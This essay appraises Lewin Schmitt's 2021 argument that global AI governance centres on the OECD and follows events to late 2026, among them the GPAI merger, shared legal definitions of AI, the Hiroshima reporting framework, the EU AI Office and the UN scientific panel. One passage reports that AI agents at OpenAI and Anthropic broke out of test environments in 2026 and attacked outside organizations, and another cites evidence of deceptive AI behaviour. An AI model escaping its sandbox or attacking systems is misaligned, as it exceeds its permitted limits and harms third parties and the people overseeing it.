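# Lewin Schmitt's argument that global AI governance is forming around the OECD

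## What Schmitt argued and how he reached it

Global AI governance is the collection of principles, rules and institutions through which governments, international organizations, companies and others try to steer artificial intelligence across borders. No single body is in charge of it. By 2021 the G7, the G20, the United Nations, the European Union, several standards bodies and a few new partnerships were working on AI policy, mostly through declarations and ethical principles and rarely through binding law. In *Mapping global AI governance*, Schmitt (2021) surveyed this field and concluded that it was showing the "first signs of consolidation". He described the emerging regime as still fragmented, with several centers, but argued that it "gravitates around" the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based body of mostly wealthy market democracies.

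Lewin Schmitt, a political scientist, worked in 2018 and 2019 as a policy analyst at the European Political Strategy Centre, the European Commission's in-house think tank. He then became a doctoral researcher in Barcelona, where he wrote the article with EU research funding.

### The terms of the claim

The OECD cannot legislate for its members or anyone else. It publishes studies and statistics, organizes reviews in which member governments examine one another's policies, and adopts recommendations, which carry political weight but no legal force. Such commitments are called soft law, as are declarations, ethical principles and codes of conduct. Hard law, such as a treaty or a statute, is binding. *Governance of artificial intelligence for health systems, WHO European Region* also includes a "supersoft" category, with the World Health Organization's ethical principles for AI as the example.

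In the study of international relations, a regime is looser than a government. Stephen Krasner's 1983 definition is standard, and *Competing ambitions regarding the global governance of artificial intelligence* applies it to AI. He defined a regime as the principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures, written or unwritten, around which "actors' expectations converge" in one area. Scholars speak of a regime complex when several overlapping institutions govern the same area and none has authority over the others. Klein and Patrick (2024), in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, thought the world would probably end up with a regime complex for AI rather than a single institution. Schmitt writes only of a regime, but what he describes would fit the term "regime complex". He calls it polycentric, meaning that it has several centers of decision, each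 with some independence.

The part of the claim about the OECD uses two more terms. Epistemic authority is the influence an organization has because others trust it as a source of knowledge. A ministry responds to this authority when it begins work on an AI strategy by looking up what the OECD has published on the subject. Norm-setting power is the ability to write principles or definitions that others adopt.

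### The matrix

Schmitt thought scholars had spent much effort on designing ideal institutions for AI and rather little on describing the existing ones. The study closest to his own was a 2019 overview by Butcher and Beridze, who called the field "unorganised" and immature. Schmitt included only initiatives with participants from more than two countries, and sorted them by whether governments or others led them and whether they worked through existing institutions or a new instrument.

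| | State-led | Not state-led |
|---|---|---|
| Existing architecture | G7; G20; UN weapons experts' group; Council of Europe | United Nations; European Commission; OECD; standards bodies (ISO/IEC and IEEE) |
| New instrument | Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI); AI Partnership for Defense | Partnership on AI |

The G7 and the G20 are clubs of large economies. G7 ministers took up AI in 2016, and in June 2018 the leaders agreed on a Common Vision with 12 commitments to human-centric AI. The UN weapons experts' group has met since 2017, under a convention on conventional weapons, to discuss weapons that select and attack targets on their own. About 90 states attended on average. They agreed on ten guiding principles in 2018 but then made slow progress because they lacked consensus. The Council of Europe is a human rights organization separate from the EU, and almost 50 states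 took part in its AI work. In September 2019 it set up a committee to examine whether a legal framework for AI was feasible.

Governments had created only two new instruments. Canada and France promoted GPAI, a partnership meant to bring experts and governments together on specific AI questions, and launched it with 13 other founding members in June 2020. The AI Partnership for Defense began in September 2020, when the Pentagon invited allies to a virtual conference on military AI.

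Among the bodies that Schmitt counts as not state-led, the UN had a Secretary-General's panel on digital cooperation and a growing number of agency programs. The European Commission had published an AI strategy in 2018 and was preparing legislation. Among the standards bodies, a joint AI subcommittee of ISO and IEC had been at work since 2017, and the engineers' association IEEE was preparing 14 AI-related standards. The Partnership on AI is the only new instrument in this group. Researchers from large American technology companies founded it in late 2016, and it had since grown to more than 50 member organizations.

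Eight of the eleven entries belong to the existing architecture (nine of twelve if ISO/IEC and IEEE are counted separately, as in Schmitt's table). Schmitt suggests that governments and organizations may have been wary of starting from scratch, or that they may have tried new instruments just as often but failed, in which case his overview would not include the failures. The matrix cannot distinguish between these explanations, and he leaves the question open.

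### From the matrix to the OECD

The OECD is one of eleven entries in the matrix, which doesn't single it out. Schmitt bases the case for its special place on the connections between the entries, starting with the OECD's *Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which the organization describes as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. An OECD committee began discussing the need for AI principles in 2016 and set up an expert group in May 2018. The group had more than 50 members from governments, universities, business, civil society and elsewhere, according to CR International's *OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence adopted & inspirational for G20*. Ministers adopted the resulting Recommendation on 22 May 2019. All 36 OECD members signed up, as did Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. Malta and Ukraine had also joined by the time Schmitt wrote.

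The Recommendation contains what people usually call the OECD AI Principles. Section 1 sets out values for "trustworthy AI", including fairness, transparency, safety and accountability. Section 2 recommends policies to governments, such as investment in research and international cooperation.

On 9 June 2019, 18 days after the OECD adopted its AI Principles, the G20's trade and digital economy ministers met in Japan and issued G20 AI Principles drawn from the OECD's text. Schmitt calls this a major achievement for the OECD because it extended the Principles to China and Russia, which are not OECD members. He also takes a speech that Xi Jinping gave to G20 leaders in November 2020 as a sign that China had fully subscribed to them.

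Schmitt writes that the G20 "endorsed" the principles, which is a little stronger than the wording of the documents. In the annex containing the principles, the G20 (2019) "supports" the values of Section 1 but only "takes note of" the policy recommendations of Section 2, which in diplomatic language commits nobody to them. The ministers also describe the G20 principles as non-binding in their statement. They went further under the Saudi presidency in 2020. In their text, reprinted in Eye of Riyadh's *G20 digital economy ministers agree to realize digital technologies*, they express support for both sections, and each country promises to advance them "in accordance with national priorities", so each government could still decide what the principles required at home.

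GPAI is also tied to the OECD, since its members committed themselves to the OECD Principles and placed its secretariat at the OECD. Schmitt finds this telling because GPAI began within the G7 and became a separate partnership with its own membership, yet still ended up housed in an established organization. (The OECD and GPAI fully combined their AI work in 2024.) He describes a "gravitational pull" towards established mechanisms, which seems to be the source of the metaphor in his conclusion.

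Finally, Schmitt describes how the OECD produces knowledge of its own. In February 2020 it opened the OECD.AI Policy Observatory, a public database meant to help governments put the Principles into practice, and it assembled a standing network of experts to give policy advice. The observatory and the network are Schmitt's main evidence of the OECD's epistemic authority. They show what the OECD provides, but he gives no figures on who used the observatory or whose policy changed because of it.

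Some of the connections are more informative than others. Twelve of GPAI's 15 founding members belonged to the OECD and had signed the Principles a year earlier, so their decision to build GPAI on the same text mostly shows that they were consistent. All G7 countries are also OECD members. The G20 connection has the most reach, because only the G20 brought in large powers that had no part in the OECD's decision, but it is also the one where governments chose the most careful wording.

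Schmitt calls the outcome polycentric because it has different communities of experts and several centers of decision, each with some autonomy. He calls it fragmented because many of these bodies have the same member countries and work on the same topics. Although he treats overlapping membership as a sign of fragmentation, he also expects it to help consolidation, presumably because a government that sits in several forums has reason to keep them consistent. Overlapping topics, he thinks, only add complexity. His description is hard to refute as it stands, since more overlap could count as evidence of either fragmentation or consolidation.

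### What "gravitates around" could mean

The claim that global AI governance is forming around the OECD could mean at least three things. Other bodies might use the OECD's texts, by adopting its principles or copying its definitions. They might be based at the OECD, with its staff running their secretariats. Or the OECD might rank above them, so that they defer to it when they disagree.

The OECD can supply texts, host other bodies or rank above them without doing all three. A parliament can copy an OECD definition into a statute and ignore everything else the organization recommends, and a partnership can keep its secretariat in Paris while its members make the decisions elsewhere. Each role would also require different evidence. Shared wording would show use of the OECD's texts, while staff, budgets and membership lists would show hosting. Evidence of rank would be cases in which a government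 or an organization gave way because the OECD had taken a position.

Schmitt argues that global AI governance is forming around the OECD through the use of its texts and its hosting of other institutions. He writes that the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) falls within the OECD's sphere of influence both organizationally, through the secretariat, and normatively, through the OECD's AI Principles. He all but rules out the OECD ranking above other institutions, and a regime with the OECD at the top would hardly be polycentric. He acknowledges that the OECD "does not have any regulatory or legislative power" and is left with soft power, which consists of knowledge, the ability to convene people, and influence over norms and agendas.

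### How far the method carries the claim

Schmitt judged the OECD to be central without measuring its centrality. He did not count citations between documents, map a network, or set a threshold for when other bodies can be said to gravitate around one. He credits the OECD with "considerable epistemic authority", but he says the same of the UN and the standards bodies, adding that the UN's many parallel initiatives undermine its authority. Authority alone therefore cannot set the OECD apart, so his argument depends on a handful of connections to the G20 and GPAI. He calls his categories "somewhat arbitrary", says that the assignment of cases to them is open to interpretation, and claims to see only the first signs of governance forming around the OECD.

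He also chose the cases. He acknowledges that dozens of other actors were active, but says he is confident that he has the most important ones. In a footnote he adds that his selection may have a geographic and linguistic bias toward the West and Europe, and invites corrections. Such a bias could well favor his conclusion, because a sample with many forums of wealthy democracies will tend to make the OECD, itself an organization of wealthy democracies, look central. His cases include no body that China leads. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, appears only as a partner of the Council of Europe's committee, although it was then preparing a global recommendation on AI ethics.

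Schmitt codes the Council of Europe as state-led and the OECD as not state-led, though states are the members of both, because he goes by who initiated the work. He explains in a footnote that the Council of Europe's governments directly mandated its AI committee, while the OECD has an independent secretariat and had shown a good deal of autonomy in driving its AI policy. The distinction is less clear than this suggests, because ministers adopted the OECD Recommendation on a committee's proposal, and delegates of member governments sit on OECD committees. Schmitt may still be right, since governments can adopt a text without having started the work, but he does not show that the secretariat, rather than the delegates, put AI on the agenda in 2016.

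Some of Schmitt's findings depend more than others on how he classifies the OECD. He reports a fairly even division of labor between governments and international organizations, and a surprising degree of initiative by the organizations. His matrix has six state-led entries and five others, including the OECD. Counting the OECD as state-led would make it seven and four. His claim that governance is gravitating toward the OECD could still hold, because the G20 could adopt the OECD's text no matter who first had the idea of writing it.

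Schmitt deliberately set aside what the initiatives contain to avoid confusing structure with substance. I expect a lawyer would object to this choice most.

Judging norm-setting power, however, requires looking at the content of the norms. Whether the G20 took over the OECD's norms depends on which sentences it adopted and how firmly, for example whether it supported a text or only took note of it. In his discussion, Schmitt takes a "quick look" at content and finds convergence on trustworthy, human-centric AI as put forward by the European Commission and the OECD. The Commission published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019, a month before the OECD adopted its Principles, so the spread of this vocabulary is evidence of the Commission's influence as well as the OECD's. Schmitt concedes that such terms are abstract and vague, and he expected governments to fight over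 their interpretation.

### What he expected to happen

The article went online on 17 August 2021, but Schmitt had submitted it on 23 January, and it describes the world of that month. Joe Biden's administration is still "incoming" in it. The EU's legislative proposal on AI is still something to expect in the first half of 2021, although the Commission had published it in April. His expectations are best read as forecasts from January 2021:

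- A binding treaty on AI in general seemed "far-fetched" to him. He thought binding results unlikely at the Council of Europe in particular, whose members then included Russia, and he proposed its work as a good indicator of what was possible. (The Council of Europe did adopt a treaty, in 2024.)
- Governments might have handed authority to international organizations only for as long as the work stayed abstract. Once it turned to hard rules, they might withdraw or stall.
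- GPAI had room to grow. A Biden administration might look for wider consensus and so help to broaden the partnership, which lacked China and Russia.
- EU legislation, once in force, would have effects well beyond the EU.
- China would take part in global governance but interpret AI ethics in its own cultural context and promote that reading abroad. How it would deal with GPAI he left open.
- Coordination would remain a struggle, as in other polycentric systems, and the OECD "may continue to play a leading role".

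Two dates in Schmitt's history of GPAI are wrong. He writes that Canada and France introduced the idea in 2017, but they announced the plan in 2018, and the G7 presidencies he says they used to launch it fell in 2018 and 2019. He dates the American change of position on GPAI to May 2019, but the news story he cites for it is from 29 May 2020. Schmitt's one-page *Correction to* the article (2022) appeared online in September 2021, and both dates remain in the online text. Neither error affects his argument, which depends on where GPAI ended up.

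Schmitt returned to the subject in his doctoral dissertation, *Global AI policy in the making* (2024), which contains three articles on AI policy. The abstract repeats the findings that international organizations showed high levels of agency and tended to handle new problems within existing frameworks. It does not mention the OECD, but a one-paragraph abstract for three articles has to leave out a lot, so the omission is weak evidence that Schmitt had changed his mind about the OECD's role.

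## The record at the OECD since 2021

### GPAI becomes part of the OECD's work

The OECD hosted GPAI's secretariat under an agreement with Canada and France that ran until December 2023. GPAI's members tried and failed to negotiate a new agreement that year, so they extended the existing one to 30 June 2024 and set up a working group to decide what should come next. The group proposed two options, which GPAI (2024) set out in a concept note for its ministers. GPAI could keep its own governance and move the secretariat out of the OECD, or it could combine with the OECD's AI program under the GPAI name. Its Executive Council chose to combine on 7 March 2024, and the ministers announced the merger in New Delhi in July.

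The concept note gives no reason for the failed talks. In *A new institution for governing AI* (Brookings, 2024), Andrew Wyckoff, a former director of the OECD's Directorate for Science, Technology and Innovation, traced GPAI's troubles to earlier choices by Canada and France. He wrote that the two countries had wanted an independent institution under their own leadership and put two national centers, in Montreal and Paris, in charge of the expert working groups, and that the other members came to feel that GPAI belonged to its founders.

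This structure also made GPAI hard to fund. A government can easily pay an international organization, but it can hardly send money to another government's research center. Prospective members had also heard that contributions would be minimal, voluntary or in kind. The secretariat never had a dependable income, and its staff turned over quickly. Wyckoff thinks a new international body needs at least $5 million to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years.

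He considers the confusion over GPAI's mission an even more fundamental problem. Experts joined believing they would recommend policy, but the United States and some large European countries insisted from the start that officials should handle policy and norms at places like the OECD and the European Commission, and that GPAI should build practical tools. The experts grew frustrated and produced little that anyone used. Meanwhile, the OECD built its own practical tools, including a scheme for classifying AI systems and a project to track AI incidents, and experts who wanted results went there.

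Wyckoff's account favors the OECD, his former employer. He treats the OECD's tools as filling a gap that GPAI had left, and doesn't consider whether GPAI struggled to find a role partly because the OECD, its host, was already doing similar work. The concept note does support him on money, though. It projects savings from no longer running two overlapping secretariats, and it cuts the annual fee for members outside the OECD from €54,000 to €20,000.

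The merged partnership began with 44 countries: the OECD's 38 members plus Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. In their New Delhi declaration, the ministers of GPAI (2024) made the OECD Recommendation on AI its basis and promised all members an "equal footing", whether or not they belonged to the OECD. Existing members must agree by consensus to admit new ones. Members are less equal on the budget. The partnership approves its budget, but that budget is also part of the overall OECD budget, which is adopted by the OECD Council, where India and Brazil have no seat.

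GPAI now has 46 member countries and the European Union, according to the OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*. The two newcomers are Malta and Saudi Arabia. Saudi Arabia's AI authority had started working with the OECD in 2024 to record AI incidents in Arabic. Before the merger, GPAI had grown from 15 members to 29 in four years. Most of the later increase came from OECD countries that joined through the merger. Senegal is the only African member. China and Russia, whose absence Schmitt noted in 2021, are still not members.

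The members' decision in March 2024 is better evidence for Schmitt's "gravitational pull" than anything he had in 2021, because they had the option of a separate secretariat and turned it down. But "pull" may be the wrong word for some of what happened. Wyckoff reports that in 2020 the United States backed hosting GPAI at the OECD, to keep the two programs coordinated, and suggested the OECD AI Principles as its foundation, so one powerful government was pushing for the arrangement. In 2024 the OECD offered an existing staff and a lower fee, and governments could have accepted for those reasons without any special trust in its knowledge. The merger therefore supports the claim that other bodies are based at the OECD, and also the claim that they use its texts, since a country must adhere to the Recommendation to join. It is not evidence that anyone defers to the OECD in a disagreement.

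The same events can also be read less favorably. Schmitt called GPAI arguably the most advanced instrument in the field, but it did not last as a separate institution. In 2023 its ministers still pledged to strengthen its "unique and independent identity". In July 2024 they placed it under the OECD's rules of procedure. I find both readings plausible, but they bear on different parts of his argument. The merger supports what he wrote about the OECD, while the failure that led to it suggests that the wider regime was less advanced in 2021 than he thought. The merger also made the field slightly less polycentric by removing one center of decision-making.

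### The definition in other people's laws

In November 2023 the OECD revised its definition of an AI system. The 2019 version described systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for "human-defined objectives". Chatbots and image generators fitted this badly, because they mainly produce content and learn much of their behavior from training data rather than from objectives someone wrote down. The new version adds content to the list of outputs and allows objectives to be "explicit or implicit".

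The OECD updated its AI Principles in May 2024 with generative AI in mind. The revised text places more emphasis on misinformation and the environment, and calls for ways to override, repair or decommission a system that threatens to cause undue harm.

The OECD's revised definition of an AI system has spread further than the rest of the revision. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI, both adopted in 2024, use nearly the same words. All three texts define an AI system as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". They differ slightly on what the outputs do, which is that they "can influence" physical or virtual environments in the OECD and EU versions and "may influence" them in the convention.

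The versions differ more on autonomy. The OECD and the Council of Europe note in a separate sentence that systems "vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment". The EU moved autonomy into the definition itself, so a system must be "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" to count. This phrase also comes from the OECD's 2019 definition.

Similar wording alone does not show who borrowed from whom, but the explanatory report to the Council of Europe convention names the OECD's revised definition as its source. The AI Act's preamble is vaguer, calling for close alignment with the work of "international organisations working on artificial intelligence". Influence probably ran in both directions, since European officials were well placed to shape the definition that European lawmakers then adopted. Most EU countries belong to the OECD, and in 2024 the EU itself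 had a seat on the bureau of the OECD's working party on AI governance.

This is the clearest case since 2021 of others using the OECD's texts, and a stronger one than the G20's cautious support in 2019. It is still narrow, because a definition determines which systems a law covers, while lawmakers decide what to require of those systems.

### From the G7's code to a published report

The G7 countries launched the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023, under Japan's presidency, in response to the rapid spread of generative AI. On 30 October, according to *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, they issued a voluntary code of conduct for organizations that develop advanced AI. It lists 11 actions, such as identifying and reducing risks, reporting publicly and helping users recognize AI-generated content.

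The G7 has no permanent secretariat to follow up on such a code. In March 2024 its ministers called on the OECD to find a way to monitor how companies applied it, according to the British government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). That summer the OECD tested a questionnaire with 20 organizations in ten countries, according to the timeline in *Hiroshima AI Process* by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group. The Hiroshima reporting framework opened on 7 February 2025 with 39 questions in seven sections.

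Microsoft was among the first companies to complete the OECD's questionnaire on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process code of conduct. Under the code, developers should identify and evaluate risks, and the OECD's first question on that subject is how an organization defines and classifies them. In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), Microsoft named three capabilities that trigger additional governance steps: significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive cyberoperations, and the ability to complete expert-level tasks autonomously. It said it would pause development and deployment if it found a risk it could not sufficiently reduce. Asked whether it uses incident reports to identify risks, Microsoft answered only "yes".

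Under the OECD's rules for this first version, the secretariat checks that an organization comes from an eligible country, has answered every question and supplied working links, but it does not assess the substance. The OECD published Microsoft's report in full on 15 April 2025 and a new one on 2 October 2026.

By then the OECD (2026) had launched version 2.0 of the questionnaire, in Paris on 28 May 2026, during France's G7 presidency. It separates model developers, application developers and deployers (organizations that put AI systems to use), so each can focus on the questions relevant to its role. It is simpler for small firms and covers AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Several questions now combine checkboxes with room for a written explanation.

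The OECD's public list contained 60 reports on 30 November 2026:

| Country of the organization | Reports published in 2025 | Reports published in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| France | 0 | 10 |
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| Other countries | 7 | 6 |
| Total | 25 | 35 |

About 44 organizations filed these reports, 16 of them in both years. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft reported twice, and Google probably did too (one American entry for 2026 has no name). Many of the others, including the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school in South Korea, are not AI developers in the usual sense.

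No French organization reported in 2025, but ten did in the year France held the G7 presidency and hosted the relaunch. Japan, where the process began, had the most reports in the first round. Participation seems to depend a good deal on which G7 government is promoting the framework, and perhaps less on the OECD's standing with companies.

Meta and xAI have never reported. The French developer Mistral pledged in May 2026 to report but had not done so by the end of November. Amazon reported in 2025 but had not yet acted on a similar pledge. Chinese developers could not take part under the original rules, which limited participation to organizations from countries that belonged to the OECD or GPAI or adhered to the OECD Recommendation.

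The same rule excludes organizations from some countries that support the G7's Hiroshima process. The process has a Friends Group of 57 countries and one region. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry et al., 2026), a study by the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, found that organizations from 13 of those countries, including Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates, cannot report. The position of three of the 13, all EU members, is uncertain. Tying the framework to the OECD gave it a secretariat but made it less global than the Friends Group.

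Companies with duties under EU law can reuse EU material for most of a report to the OECD. The French AI safety center CeSIA compared version 2.0 with the AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models. According to the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, CeSIA found that 80% of the questions concern matters that the EU rules also cover. Of those, 58% align strongly or partly with the EU rules, which is a little under half of all the questions. *Bridging frameworks* recommends that companies reuse their EU evidence in their OECD reports, which are public. But the OECD states that reporting does not amount to compliance with any other framework, so an OECD report does not fulfil a company's EU duties.

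### How much the reports are worth

Companies face no penalty for not reporting, and the OECD doesn't verify the reports it receives. The original rules allowed it to remove an organization from its page of participants for providing inaccurate information or acting contrary to its own report, but this would depend on someone discovering the problem.

Bogen and colleagues read the 24 reports available by late November 2025 and found most answers high-level and difficult to verify. Companies described safety tests but rarely gave error rates or benchmark results, and most did not separate current practices from plans. The reports were also difficult to compare, because thirteen organizations wrote about company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on models. Length ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Some companies gave links instead of answers. Anthropic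 (2025), for example, referred readers to its Transparency Hub for its definition of risk. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all filed reports and are all donors to Brookings, so Bogen and colleagues had no obvious motive to be harsh.

The OECD's own assessment was more favorable. The OECD (2025) concluded that leading developers were "taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure, but it relied on what the developers had written about themselves in the first reports.

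The OECD, however, presents the framework as public reporting rather than an audit. It argues that when organizations answer the same questions in public, customers, researchers and competitors can compare them and good practices can spread. Version 2.0 makes this argument more convincing. Of the 31 organizations that reported between June and September 2026, 26 build or deploy AI agents, according to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*. Twenty of the 26 report specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, but only eight of the 26 describe assessments that also cover the tools, data and connected systems an agent can reach. A customer can now ask the other 18 why they don't. But the customer can't learn from the count whether the eight do what they describe, and I don't think better questions can fix this without some outside check.

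The framework bears on Schmitt's claim mainly as another example of work based at the OECD. The OECD also wrote the questions, which gives it some influence over what companies disclose. But the G7 wrote the code and asked for the monitoring, so the OECD is working for the G7 here.

The OECD's growth does not show how much influence it has relative to other bodies. Governments everywhere became more interested in AI after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and an organization can gain members and projects while its share of AI governance work shrinks. Much of this record also comes from the OECD and a former official, who would have less reason to write about the times when governments chose to work through other bodies.

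## The record of institutions built outside the OECD

### A treaty that no country has ratified

The OECD can recommend rules on AI but cannot make them binding, so governments that wanted binding rules had to work elsewhere. In 2024 the Council of Europe adopted a treaty on AI and the EU adopted its AI Act. Both take their definition of an AI system from the OECD, but not their obligations.

The treaty is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. It opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, and the Council of Europe (2026) describes it as the first legally binding international treaty of its kind. Governments that join must assess the risks AI poses to human rights and democracy and give people a way to challenge harmful uses. The convention covers public authorities and companies acting for them, with an exception for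 national security.

For other companies, each party decides how to address the risks. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles to private actors, while Ukraine has promised "other appropriate measures". The EU will rely on the AI Act, so the convention probably adds little for companies there.

In late October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed the EU and 20 countries as signatories. Fifteen of the countries belong to the Council of Europe, and the other five are Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Twelve of the 20 countries are not OECD members.

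The convention is not in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. Only the EU, which is not a member, has ratified it, on 15 May 2026, and the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026) has no November entry for it. If four more countries, at least three of them member states, ratified it before the end of December 2026, it would take effect on 1 April 2027.

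Schmitt was too pessimistic about whether governments could agree on a binding AI treaty. The Council of Europe had removed one obstacle in March 2022, when it expelled Russia after the invasion of Ukraine. Schmitt's suggestion that governments might stall over binding rules has held up better. More than two years after the Council's convention opened for signature, no country has ratified it, so it does not yet bind anyone. This may be an ordinary delay, since treaties often start slowly because parliaments have to approve them.

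### The EU's powers over AI companies

The EU can do what the Council of Europe cannot, which is to pass a law that applies directly in its 27 member countries and to foreign companies that sell there. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its rules take effect in stages:

| Date | Rules that begin to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on certain AI practices |
| August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose AI models |
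| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers over those models; transparency rules for chatbots, deepfakes and other AI-generated content |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Main duties for high-risk AI systems in listed uses, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | The same duties for high-risk AI built into certain regulated products |

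Providers must notify the Commission when they are developing one of the most advanced models, and they must assess and reduce its systemic risks. Since August 2026 the Commission's AI Office can demand documents and access to a model for testing. It can require a company to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, ask it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), published by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company can be fined just for refusing a formal request or answering it inaccurately. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* counts these among the most far-reaching powers any government has claimed over frontier AI.

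According to the European Commission, the AI Office's first tool is the "technical compliance dialogue", in which officials question a company about its practices and press it to improve them. The office reserves its formal powers, including fines, for cases that the dialogues fail to settle. The Commission also says that most of the relevant companies have signed its code of practice for general-purpose AI models.

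Such a case may come soon. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments. OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's Claude attacked three organizations. The Commission sent both companies requests for information in October. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, adds that the Commission was still assessing the replies. The outcome may depend on the Act's exemption for research, since both incidents happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment, but some legal experts doubt this.

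Both companies also report under the OECD's voluntary Hiroshima framework, but the OECD has no means of asking them what went wrong in July. The Commission can ask, and both companies answered. The Commission therefore matters more than the OECD for the handful of companies that build the most capable models.

Schmitt expected EU legislation to have effects well beyond the EU, and an inquiry into two American companies supports that expectation. The EU's AI Act is weaker evidence against his doubts about binding international agreement, because EU countries had already given the EU the power to legislate for them, usually by majority vote. No other international body working on AI has a similar power.

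Even the EU postponed some of its binding rules before they took effect. The main duties for high-risk systems were supposed to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI built into products, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, delayed them by 16 and 12 months respectively. Those duties affect a great many European businesses. The law did not delay the EU's powers over general-purpose models, which mostly affect a few foreign companies.

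### A seat for every government

The OECD's other gap is its membership, since most countries have no seat there or in GPAI. All 193 UN members sit in the General Assembly, which in August 2025 adopted resolution A/RES/79/325 without a vote, creating an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel is supposed to inform policy without prescribing it, and both bodies deal only with non-military AI.

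The consensus ended in February 2026, when the General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The panel's members serve as individuals rather than as government delegates. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

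The panel wrote its first report in three months and released it on 1 July 2026. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* covers seven domains, from the science of AI to child safety, and its central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. It also describes a dilemma for governments, which need solid evidence before they regulate but may run out of time if they wait for it. In the press release, quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), Bengio cited growing evidence of deceptive behavior by AI systems and said that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable systems will not cause catastrophic harm.

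The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026), by China's state news agency Xinhua, reports a call for an inclusive and collaborative system of governance. It also reports that participants urged a move from abstract ethics to implementation, but it mentions no commitment by any government. The resolution provides for the co-chairs to summarize the discussion, not for the meeting to produce a treaty.

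In *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), New York University's Center on International Cooperation points to a more basic obstacle, which is that governments and companies do not agree on the risks, the safeguards required or who should set them. The second Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027 and will use the panel's next annual report as an input.

The Dialogue competes little with the OECD, because the OECD never claimed to be a meeting place for all governments. The panel competes more directly. Schmitt attributed the OECD's special position partly to its epistemic authority, and the panel gives governments another source of expert knowledge, with members from all five UN regions. Although the OECD and the UN announced in September 2024 that they would cooperate on regular assessments of AI's risks and opportunities, the General Assembly later gave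 the job of assessment to its own panel.

Schmitt argued that the UN's many parallel initiatives undermined its authority, and a single panel with a clear mandate partly fixes that. But the panel has published only one report. The OECD has years of policy data and a permanent staff, and a ministry drafting an AI strategy will find more practical help there than in the panel's survey of the science. An official in a country outside the OECD may still prefer the UN's report, because her government helped appoint the people who wrote it.

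### Summits and the testing of advanced models

Britain started a separate effort in November 2023, when it invited governments and companies to Bletchley Park to discuss the risks of the most capable AI models. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration recognizing that these models could cause catastrophic harm. They also backed an international scientific report on AI safety. Bengio chairs the report, and the OECD, the UN and the EU each sent an adviser to it.

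The summits then grew and changed their subject:

- In Seoul, in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks for their most advanced models.
- In Paris, in February 2025, France widened the agenda to jobs, investment and the environment. About 60 countries signed the final statement, including China, but the United States and Britain refused.
- In Delhi, in February 2026, India put development and access first. More than 80 countries endorsed a voluntary declaration, and this time both the United States and China were among them.

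No permanent organization runs the summits. Each host sets the agenda, which helps to explain why safety was the whole subject in 2023 and one of many by 2026. The OECD contributed to several summits as an adviser and a participant, but the hosts were governments that wanted to run the event themselves.

The most durable product of the summits is a network of government institutes that test AI models. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names.

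These institutes employ engineers who run experiments on models, which the OECD cannot do. Companies have given the British and American institutes access to some models before release. The network's members have also tested the same models together, including in a 2025 exercise on AI agents, to see whether their methods give the same results.

Early proposals for the network included a permanent secretariat at the OECD or the UN, but neither organization got it. The United States chaired the network first, and Britain took over as coordinator in December 2025.

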